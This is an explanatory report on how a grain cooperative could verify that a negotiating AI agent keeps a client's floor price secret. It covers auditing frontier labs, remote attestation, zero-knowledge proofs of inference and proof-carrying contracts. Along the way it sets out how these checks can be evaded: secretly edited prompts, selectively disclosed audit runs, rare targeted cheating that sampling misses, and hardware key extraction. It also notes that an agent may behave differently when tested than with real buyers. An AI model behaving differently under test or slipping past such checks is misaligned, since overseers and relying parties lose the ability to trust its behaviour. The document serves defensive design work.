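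*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms on which the AI company Anthropic has given METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

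Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh in the cooperative's case, because the cooperative would want the auditor to leave out its floor price, which is customer data. But it needs to see the scope, the conclusion and any failures, and a firm that redacted those would give the auditor good reason to complain.

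### When the agent changes

An auditor's opinion describes the agent as it was when tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an opinion misleading within days or weeks. They want each opinion to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

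It is hard to decide which changes to an agent should invalidate an auditor's opinion. Suppose the opinion on the grain agent lists the hashes of its weights and prompt, and lapses when either changes. If the firm edits the prompt every two weeks and a new review takes three weeks, the opinion is never current. If the opinion lapses only after material changes, someone has to decide what is material, and the firm would like to make that decision itself. Even a small edit may be material, since one new sentence telling the agent to close deals quickly could easily do more harm than a new model.

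A sensible compromise is for the auditor to leave behind automatic tests. The auditor's opinion would end if the model's weights changed, but a new prompt would only suspend it until the agent passed the tests again. If the prompt changed every two weeks and retesting took a day, the opinion would be current for thirteen days out of every fourteen. The auditor would have to vary the tests and keep them from the firm, or the firm would gradually learn to write prompts that pass them.

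None of this helps if the cooperative doesn't hear that the prompt has changed. A firm can edit the prompt without telling anyone and keep showing customers last month's opinion. An auditor who visits once a year will not notice, so the opinion also needs a technical check that the agent in use is the one that was audited.

### Certification and accreditation

In an audit, an auditor gives a reasoned opinion about a particular organisation or system, while in certification, a certifier decides whether something meets a published standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that auditors and certifiers are competent. In the grain trade, for example, a laboratory can certify that a load meets the standard for its grade, and an accreditation body can inspect the laboratory.

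The cooperative needs auditors to be accredited because it can't easily tell a good test from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors with several tiers and specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

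Some American states have taken first steps toward regulating AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reports that California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state might license them. The cooperative can use a registry to identify an auditor, but how well registration indicates competence will depend on the standards.

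Certification also needs a standard to assess the agent against. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a voluntary risk-management framework for AI in 2023, which the Transparency Coalition describes as the only generally recognised one. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the startup AIUC has released a separate framework for AI safety audits. A certifier of negotiating agents would need something much narrower, such as a standard promise never to disclose a client's reservation value, with a definition of disclosure and a test for it.

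Such a certificate would probably suit the cooperative better than an audit of its own. The cooperative could ask every firm that wants its business for the same certificate, and it would not have to read a long report. But it would have to accept the standard's definition of disclosure. If the standard allowed an agent to reply "I can neither confirm nor deny", the cooperative could not complain afterwards that this reply revealed that a floor existed.

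### What exists so far

Most of the recent activity concerns the companies that develop frontier models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every such company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing the growth in models' capabilities. The evaluators would report incidents, help assess training as well as finished models, and verify that companies keep to their safety practices and commitments. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

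This is delegated verification of a commitment, though here a company makes the promise and the public relies on it. If a company announced that it had slowed down, few outsiders could tell whether it had. Amodei committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun to receive access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Critics fear that evaluators who share an office with employees will grow too friendly with them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

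OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding" when the companies agreed to it on 29 September. The companies are to set up internal controls on their models, assign a dedicated team to manage the controls, have an external auditor verify that they work, and have an independent board committee review the auditor's reports.

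The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since accepted several, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards for the controls they will audit are due. That may be harmless, since an auditor could help improve the standards, but the commitments are voluntary and set no date for completing an audit.

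Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and also covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of results. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators into their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and the leading companies have discussed creating one.

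In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's detailed proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

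Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone must tell the people affected when a check fails, and the company must be obliged to fix the problem. The cooperative has a modest advantage here because it can refuse to hire an agent without a current certificate, whereas the public can't easily avoid the effects of a dangerous model.

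### What an auditor would have to add

All of these schemes judge how a company manages the dangers of its technology, but the cooperative wants to know whether one agent will keep one promise. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that only deploy or integrate models built by others, which probably describes the grain firm. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer guards its weights well and prevents its models from helping with cyberattacks, and the cooperative would still not know whether its floor was safe.

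Such an audit is partly relevant here. Brundage and colleagues list unintended behaviour among the risks to examine, such as an AI system harming a user by pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that leaks floors by mistake could count as an example. But if the firm has instructed its agent to favour a certain buyer, the agent is behaving as intended, and the developer's safety practices have little to do with it.

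An auditor of the grain agent would first need a written promise that defines the forbidden kinds of disclosure precisely enough to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. For example, a test that searches for the figure 200 would not reliably measure whether the agent kept its promise.

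A better test would measure how much a buyer could learn about the floor. The auditor could run several hundred simulated sales, each with a floor picked at random between $180 and $220. An analyst would then study everything a buyer would have seen, including the offers and the timing of replies, and guess the floor. Without the transcript, the best guess is always $200, which is wrong by $10 on average. If the analyst's guesses are wrong by only $2 on average, the agent is revealing most of the secret. For the agent whose first three offers gave away its floor, the error would be close to zero.

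No useful agent could keep the error at $10, because the buyer learns from what it accepts and refuses. If the agent accepts $190, the buyer knows the floor is no higher than that, and if it walks away, the floor is probably higher. The cooperative would have to decide before the test how much leakage it could tolerate. The result would also be useful evidence only if the agent behaves with real buyers as it does with the auditor, which is a serious assumption for current models.

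The auditor would then have to check that this result holds in the firm's actual business. It would need to record which weights and prompt it tested, confirm that real buyers deal with the same version, and sample real conversations and payments. It would also need to look for ways around the agent, such as an employee with access to the list of floors.

Finally, the opinion should name the cooperative as a party entitled to rely on it. Otherwise, an auditor whose only contract is with the grain firm may not be liable to the cooperative for a careless opinion, and liability is one of the reasons to trust auditors.

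### Finding enough auditors

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a job that none of its members knows how to do. Many people with the right experience presumably work for the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between the industry and auditing, in either direction. This would help keep auditors independent, but it would also temporarily keep some qualified people from auditing.

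One reply is to spend money. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Together that is at least $400 million a year, which would pay for about a thousand specialists if each cost $400,000 a year, far more than a team of six. But some of the money will presumably go to things other than salaries, and new auditors need time to gain experience.

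There are also ways to use the existing experts better. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack a specialty, and automate procedures where they can. Elon Musk has called for leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. That would draw on people who already have the skills, but each company would have to show unreleased work to its rivals.

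The shortage should be less severe for an agent like the cooperative's. The grain firm's developers may have done little more than write a prompt and connect a rented model to a message filter and a payment system. Under Chiodo's rule, the audit team needs people who understand those things, an accountant, and someone who knows the grain trade. Such people are fairly easy to find, but they could not judge the rented model's internal workings. They would have to test it by its inputs and outputs alone, unless one of the scarce specialists had already audited the model's developer.

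## The case for attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A cooperative that relies on an auditor's opinion has to trust the auditor. Supporters of technical checks want to replace that opinion with a calculation that anyone can repeat. A chip can sign a statement of which program it is running, and a firm can attach to its agent's reply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. The cooperative's software can check either kind of evidence, as can a buyer, a rival firm or an expert in a lawsuit, and they will all get the same answer. Friendship with the firm's staff can't affect the result, because the software has no discretion. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system for proving the output of language models, writes that a cryptographic proof "can be checked by anyone, at any later time, without the weights".

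Technical checks can also examine every reply the agent sends, whereas an auditor who traces 60 sales out of 1,000 may miss the one that matters. The firm doesn't have to show an outsider its model or its other clients' conversations. The checks can also run continuously, so they would catch a change to the prompt between an auditor's visits.

### What remote attestation settles

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The grain firm could run its agent in one, on its own server, and in principle be unable to read the agent's memory or alter its code. Remote attestation lets someone far away confirm which program is running there. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the usual procedure:

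1. The hardware measures the program as it loads, which means computing a hash of it.
2. The hardware puts the hash in a report and signs the report with a key tied to the chip.
3. The cooperative's software confirms, using certificates from the chip maker, that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It then compares the hash with a reference value, which is the hash that the right program should have.

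The cooperative no longer has to trust the hash the firm emails, because the hardware of the computer that answers buyers supplies the evidence. If an auditor's opinion lists the hashes of the agent's weights and prompt, the cooperative's software can check each morning that the opinion still applies to the agent in use.

The report covers only what the hardware measured, though. A program may load a library, a prompt or a weights file after it starts, and any of these can change without changing the program's hash. For a language model, Imamura suggests making the server software public. The software would then hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the signed report. The cooperative can trust this hash because it knows what the server software does. The firm would have to treat the prompt the same way.

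A more basic difficulty is where the reference value comes from. If the program is open source, and compiling the source always gives the same file, the cooperative can have any programmer compile it and compute the hash. If the firm keeps its code secret, it has to supply the reference value itself. The cooperative then learns, in Imamura's words, only that "something with this digest is running" (a digest is a hash). A firm could publish the hash of an agent that gives one favoured buyer the floor price, and every attestation would still be valid.

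### From a fingerprint to a property

Computer scientists saw this gap more than twenty years ago and proposed property-based attestation, in which the evidence covers what a program does as well as which program it is. In the early schemes, a trusted party inspected the acceptable programs beforehand, so the owner had to show that party the code. Imamura proposes running the inspection inside a trusted execution environment, so that nobody outside the firm sees the code.

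Suppose the grain firm has written a secret program that filters the agent's messages. The firm first gives the source code to a building program that runs in a trusted environment. The builder compiles the source and issues a signed certificate linking the source's hash to the compiled program's hash. The firm then gives the same source to an auditing program, also in a trusted environment. The auditor runs the tests its settings specify, such as scanning for known faults, running the code on random inputs, checking a formal proof or having an AI model review the code. Its certificate links the source's hash to the test results. Finally, the firm runs the filter, and the hardware attests the compiled filter's hash.

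The cooperative's software only has to compare hashes. The hash of the running filter must equal the one in the builder's certificate, and both certificates must give the same hash for the source. If both checks pass, the running filter was built from the source code that got those results, so the firm can't show a good audit of one program and run another.

The builder and the auditing program have to be public, or the cooperative would be trusting whoever supplied their hashes. Someone competent still needs to read them, but one careful reading can serve every firm and customer that uses them, which is much less work than inspecting each firm's code.

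A model's weights don't need compiling, so no builder is needed. The auditing program runs a benchmark on the weights, and the certificate gives the score. For the grain agent, the benchmark could be the auditor's leakage test. The cooperative would learn that the agent now bargaining is the one that was tested, and that the analyst's estimates of its floors were off by, say, $7 on average. This would check the agent's disposition without the firm revealing its weights.

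Imamura's prototype is much more modest. It takes a short Python program, checks the syntax, scans for security faults with a standard tool and produces a signed certificate. It doesn't build anything or test a language model. The certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. A proof checker can establish a theorem, given its assumptions, while testing with random inputs shows only that no failure turned up.

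Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. This matters a lot when the test involves chance. If a leaky agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the firm runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is about 64%, and the firm could show a genuine certificate for that pass. Imamura's remedy is for the relying party to specify in advance which audits it requires and with which settings. The cooperative should probably also choose the random numbers that generate the simulated sales, and reveal them only after the firm has fixed the agent's weights. Otherwise the firm could keep adjusting the agent until it passed on those particular sales.

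### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation depends on the signing key staying in the chip, because anyone who has the key can forge attestation reports. Two attacks published in 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted such keys. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail on servers with DDR5, the current type. In both, the researchers fitted a device between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The chips' encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, so an attacker who watches for long enough can recognise values and deduce the key. Imamura puts the cost of the equipment for TEE.fail at under a thousand dollars.

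An attacker has to open the server to do this, so a remote hacker can't. Intel and AMD both said that they don't design their products to resist attacks of this kind. Nvidia's white paper on the protected mode of its H100 chip also lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an overview of the field by the technology company noze.

That is a fair position if the danger is a thief in somebody else's data centre, but in the grain case the party with a reason to cheat owns the server. A firm with a skilled engineer could recover the price of the equipment from a single $5,000 bribe and reuse the equipment for its other 299 clients. Attestation from a machine in the firm's own office is therefore weak evidence against deliberate fraud, though it would still catch an employee who changed the prompt carelessly.

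The main defence in 2026 is to have a third party host the machine. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, and suggests large cloud companies, which keep their servers in guarded buildings whose locations are often secret. The cooperative's software should then accept reports only from chips known to be in such a building, because anyone who takes a key from one chip can use it to sign a false report from anywhere. If a weakness is discovered, the chip maker can also revoke the affected versions. Old certificates then fail, and the firm has to repeat its builds and audits on updated machines. Revocation doesn't help against an attack that nobody has noticed. The cooperative therefore relies on the cloud company's guards and on the chip maker, neither of which has much stake in the price of grain.

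### Proving what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) needs no special chip. The firm first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value, like a hash, that prevents the firm from swapping them later. The firm must then prove that the committed weights, applied to a given conversation, produce the reply the agent sent.

To do so it expresses the computation as equations. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and there is a neat way to check a multiplication without repeating it. Take a tiny layer with inputs 3 and 5 and two outputs:

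y₀ = 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26

y₁ = 3 × 1 + 5 × 7 = 38

The verifier picks a random number z and checks a single equation that combines both outputs:

y₀ + z·y₁ = 3(2 + z) + 5(4 + 7z)

The right-hand side is always 26 + 38z, so the true outputs pass for any z. Suppose the prover claims 36 and 37 instead. The left-hand side becomes 36 + 37z, which equals 26 + 38z only if z is 10. A verifier that picks z from two billion possibilities will almost certainly detect the false claim. But a prover that knew z would be 10 could have chosen these false outputs, so it has to commit to its outputs before anyone picks z. In practice, software computes z by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far. The prover can't control the result, and anyone can repeat the check years later.

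*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this identity to whole tables. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes a billion small multiplications, but the identity reduces the constraints to prove to around two million. Unlike in the tiny example, a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the verifier, and the prover shows that the equation holds for the numbers inside the commitment.

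Some steps, such as taking exponentials, don't fit simple equations. The prover handles these by showing that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that the output of one layer has to be the input of the next. Many computers can then work on one proof at the same time.

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded, so the results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change one word of a reply and, with it, every word after. Proofs need exact whole numbers, so Sable defines an integer version of a model and proves exactly what that version does. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (weights), picks the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original at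 only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. That need not make it a worse negotiator. Solberg found that the integer versions of two related models came within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But the firm has to use the integer version with buyers, and anyone who tests the agent's discretion has to test that version too.

Once these details are right, a false claim would pass Sable's check with a probability of about 1 in 10³¹, by Solberg's calculation. No auditor can match that reliability, but the figure applies only to the claim that a particular model produced a particular reply, and it assumes that the software has no bugs.

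### What the proofs cost

The standard objection to zero-knowledge proofs has been that they take too long to generate. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. A prover that already has the finished reply can run the model over all of it in one pass, as Sable does, so the proof takes far less time.

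In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues timed zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2-7B with a consumer graphics card. Proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4. Their own protocol took about 6 milliseconds to commit to the computation and 12 to check it. It is faster because the verifier checks only one random path through the model. The server commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks an output neuron at random and checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the values of the neurons that feed it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input.

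The protocol is faster but offers a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It protects against a server that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's values. The protocol distinguished Llama-2-7B's chat version from the base version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. But if a server alters a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through it, and a verifier would need around 12,000 paths to be 95% sure of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the values, and all of them failed, but they leave protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem for language models. The protocol therefore suits a cooperative worried about being switched to a cheaper model at harvest time much better than one worried about an altered sentence in a message to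 one buyer. It also reveals some of the model's weights.

Full proofs have become much faster. Sable proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. Solberg estimates that it takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, though part of the gain presumably comes from newer hardware. Hardware makes a large difference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed another prover on an ordinary server processor at 57 tokens a minute, for a model less than a hundredth the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

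Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles Llama 4 Maverick. That model has about 400 billion parameters and uses some 16 billion of them for each token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers have proved its protocol sound in Lean. But its default proof covers much less, checking only the one token that follows a window of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

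| System and model | Time to prove | Size of proof | What a valid proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | The committed model computed this output |
| Anchuri and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | The output very probably didn't come from a substantially different model |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | The committed integer model produced the whole reply |
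| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | By default, the committed integer model would choose this one next token |

Attested hardware still adds far less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% for protected mode on Nvidia's H100. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that speed, a company that answers billions of requests a day cannot prove every response.

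Guo and colleagues' answer is to prove only a sample. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and afterwards demands proof for the replies it received. The firm can go on using floating-point numbers, because the proof measures how far the scores it gave to possible next tokens lie from those of an exact calculation. Rounding leaves small, stable differences, and a cheaper model leaves larger ones. Suppose a firm cheats on 10% of requests and each proof has only a 1% chance of exposing a false reply. The number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching the firm is

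N = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to the layers of a model, and has reached the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though in a single run.

Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider deviates on at least a tenth of its requests, because cheating less often would save too little money to be worthwhile. This assumption is sensible for a firm that cuts costs but wrong for one that takes bribes. If the grain firm cheats in one conversation out of 10,000, the same 3,000 tests have about a 0.3% chance of catching it. If it cheats only when dealing with a particular buyer, the auditor's tests will never trigger the cheating.

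### Proofs about tests and training

The same techniques can prove how a model scores on a test. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer can't train the model to pass that test. The auditor never sees the weights. The attested audit also needed the developer to commit before the test was chosen.

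For the grain agent, an auditor could write 100 conversations in which a buyer presses for the floor, each ending with a reply that reveals it. The firm would prove how likely its committed model is to produce those replies. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a test of 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters takes 131 seconds, so 100 tests would take under four hours. Their estimate is the sum of separately timed operations, and a complete system may be slower. The tests would also miss leaks the auditor hadn't thought of, because a model that is unlikely to reveal the floor in one wording may reveal it in another.

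Proving how a developer trained a model would be even more informative, since it could rule out training that rewarded closing deals quickly, but it is not feasible for large models. Liang and colleagues list an earlier system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and a language model is thousands of times larger. The cooperative therefore has to leave the training records to a human auditor.

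### The grain agent's two promises

Attested hardware suits the floor promise well. The firm can put the short program that refuses any contract below $200 into a trusted environment in a cloud company's data centre, where the program creates its own key for signing contracts. The cooperative tells buyers that it will honour only contracts signed with that key. The program is short enough to publish, so the cooperative can compute the reference value without relying on the firm. This arrangement settles whether every sale goes through the barrier, which was one of the facts the barrier left open.

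*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes oracles, components that fetch outside data and can guarantee its source. An oracle could show that a statement of the firm's account came from the bank's website. But it could not show that the firm has no second account from which it pays a secret freight rebate, so it would not settle whether the contract price is the net price.

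Trusted hardware can support the secrecy promise in a way that no auditor can, by hiding the floor from the firm's own staff. The cooperative can encrypt the floor so that only the attested agent can decrypt it, which prevents an employee from reading the figure and selling it to a buyer. Staff could still pose as buyers and infer the floor from the agent's offers, so the cooperative still needs the leakage test.

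Proofs of inference would show that the agreed model and prompt produced every reply. This would rule out switching to a cheaper model at harvest, adding an instruction to the prompt, or having an employee rewrite a message before it goes out. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If the firm makes 1,000 sales a year and each takes ten replies, the 10,000 proofs would take one graphics processor eleven days and cost about $640, compared with $60,000 for the thorough human audit in the earlier example. Checking each proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, so a cooperative with 33 replies to check would need about ten minutes and 5 gigabytes of downloads.

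Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, which is harmless if the firm uses an open model such as Qwen but unacceptable if the model is secret. The verifier also has to know the prompt, which contains the floor, so the cooperative can check these proofs but a buyer can't.

Many firms will rent a model over the internet, so they will have no weights to hash or commit to. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, propose a document that lists each component of an agent and the kind of proof that component can supply. For a rented model, the proof is a notarised record of the encrypted connection, which shows that a given text came from the developer's server. A notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that supplies such proofs for each of its decisions. The cooperative would still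 have to trust the developer to run the model it advertises, but it would no longer have to trust the grain firm to pass on the replies unaltered.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that whoever runs the agent can still hold back or delay its outputs. The firm could get ten genuine replies from the model and send the buyer the one it liked best. Sable prevents this for a given prompt by drawing the model's random choices from a number the client supplies. An attested agent could also number its messages, so the cooperative would notice a gap if the firm withheld one.

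A proof of inference cannot show that a reply was discreet. If the agreed model, running with the agreed prompt, tells a buyer that the members voted for $200 last week, the proof of that reply is still valid.

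## The case for checking each action instead of the agent

Even if the cooperative can reliably identify the agent, it still has to guess what the agent will do. Some computer scientists think that checking each action could remove the need to guess. If an action can take effect only with a proof that it keeps the agreement, the agreement holds even when the agent is careless, bribed or hijacked. The short program that refuses any grain contract below $200 already works this way, so the people who rely on it don't need to judge the agent's character. But most promises are harder to check than a minimum price.

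### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. An application often needs only some of the data packets arriving from the network, so it gives the operating system a small program that picks them out. The program runs fastest inside the system's kernel, where a faulty one could corrupt the whole machine. The kernel could accept only programs that a trusted person has signed. But Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

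Necula's alternative was to make the program's author supply a proof. The machine's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. A fixed procedure then uses the policy and the program's instructions to compute a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The author proves this statement and attaches the proof to the program. The receiving machine recomputes the statement and checks the proof against it. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the program still obeys the policy.

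The untrusted side therefore does the hard work of finding the proof, while a basic checker for Necula's proofs takes only a couple of pages of code. Necula and Lee had already tried this on packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further checks. The machine's owner has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the code's author.

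Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula doubted that finished programs of realistic size could be verified, and saw more promise in compilers that produce a proof while they translate the source code. A language model has no such source code, because training sets its weights. Nobody knows how to prove that billions of weights will never produce an indiscreet reply.

### A contract for a family trip

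*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring a proof about each action instead of the agent. In its example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which has an incentive to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The two sides sign a contract written in a formal language.

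| Part of the contract | In the travel example |
|---|---|
| Clauses, which must hold at every instant | Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros. The passport goes only to the consulate. Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. |
| Goal | Confirmed rooms for all three nights, and a granted visa |
| Custody | The passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget |
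| Termination | A refund of the fee if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The agency's agent runs inside a sealed-off environment that Ciliberto and colleagues call the Airlock. Its software is open, and both sides use remote attestation to confirm which version is running. The Airlock holds the passport and the fee. The agent can affect the outside world only through five tools, which get a hotel rated, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. Every tool call must come with a proof written in Lean.

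The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. (If the agent could choose the statement, it could prove something trivial.) Each tool has a model, a description of every state that a call might lead to, including failures, delays and changes that other people make in the meantime. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(s, s′) mean that a particular call, starting in s, might pass through s′. If the agent sees only a view v of the current state, it has to prove that

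for every s with View(s) = v and C(s): D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

In other words, the call must be safe in every situation that the agent can't rule out. Without the requirement of at least one s′, a call that the model didn't cover would pass, because "every possible outcome keeps the clauses" is true when the model lists no outcomes.

Suppose the agent has booked nothing yet. It asks for the Hotel Aurora's rating and gets 8, then tries to book the first night for at most 900 euros, fees included. The family's commitments will be 900 euros if the booking succeeds and 0 if it fails, both below 2,000. The passport stays where it is, and the rating is above 7. Lean's automation can prove all this, so the Airlock accepts the call and books the room.

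The agent could not book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the commission. A night there cost only 260 euros, but the Belvedere had no recorded rating, so the statement the agent had to prove was false and the Airlock rejected the call. The agent requested a rating and got a 5, then requested another and got the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. The Airlock blocked the booking without any information about the commission. It also stops the agent from sending the passport to another address in response to an email posing as the visa office. The agent may accept the email as real, but it can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate.

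The budget clause also has to allow for hotels that charge late. The payment tool therefore records each payment instruction, with its maximum amount, before sending it to the payment provider, and never deletes or lowers an entry. As long as the provider respects the maximum,

amount charged ≤ limits issued ≤ amounts recorded ≤ 2,000 euros

at every moment, including after the contract has closed.

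A clause can also be broken while the agent is thinking, so the Airlock runs a control routine between calls. If waiting longer might break a clause, the routine corrects the problem or closes the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget. Say the budget is $100, the agent has spent $80, the jobs cost $2 a minute and shutting them down takes five minutes. The clause counts the cost of shutting down, so the agent has in effect committed $90. The routine can safely wait up to five minutes before it has to stop the jobs. If the agent asks to start more jobs, raising the cost to $5 a minute, the agent can't prove the call safe, because $80 plus $25 is over the budget.

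Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent calls the settlement tool with a proof that the goal holds, and the Airlock pays the agency. This arrangement prevents the family from withholding the fee and the agency from collecting it early.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main theorems. Under the commitment theorem, the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. Under the completion theorem, the contract ends in at most one of three ways. It may never start, because its starting conditions weren't met. It may settle, in which case the goal held when settlement began. Or the Airlock may terminate it after finding a condition for termination, such as a refused visa. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

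Neither theorem guarantees the family a trip. An agent that can't find any proofs will book nothing, and the family will get its 300 euros back after 30 days.

The theorems, and their extension from the Airlock's records to the real world, depend on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What could break it in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the checker |
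| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a call can reach | A retried booking reserves the money twice, and the model allows for only one reservation |
| Initialization and control | The contract starts only when the clauses hold, and the control routine never breaks them | The routine waits past the deadline |
| Execution integrity | The call that runs is the one whose proof the Airlock checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
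| Fidelity | The Airlock's records stay true of the world | The payment provider charges more than the limit |
| Adequacy | Meeting the clauses and the goal is enough to protect what the parties wanted to protect | The agent books three nights in three different cities, which the goal as written allows |
| Isolation | The agent affects the world only through the contract's tools | The agent has its own email account and a copy of the passport |

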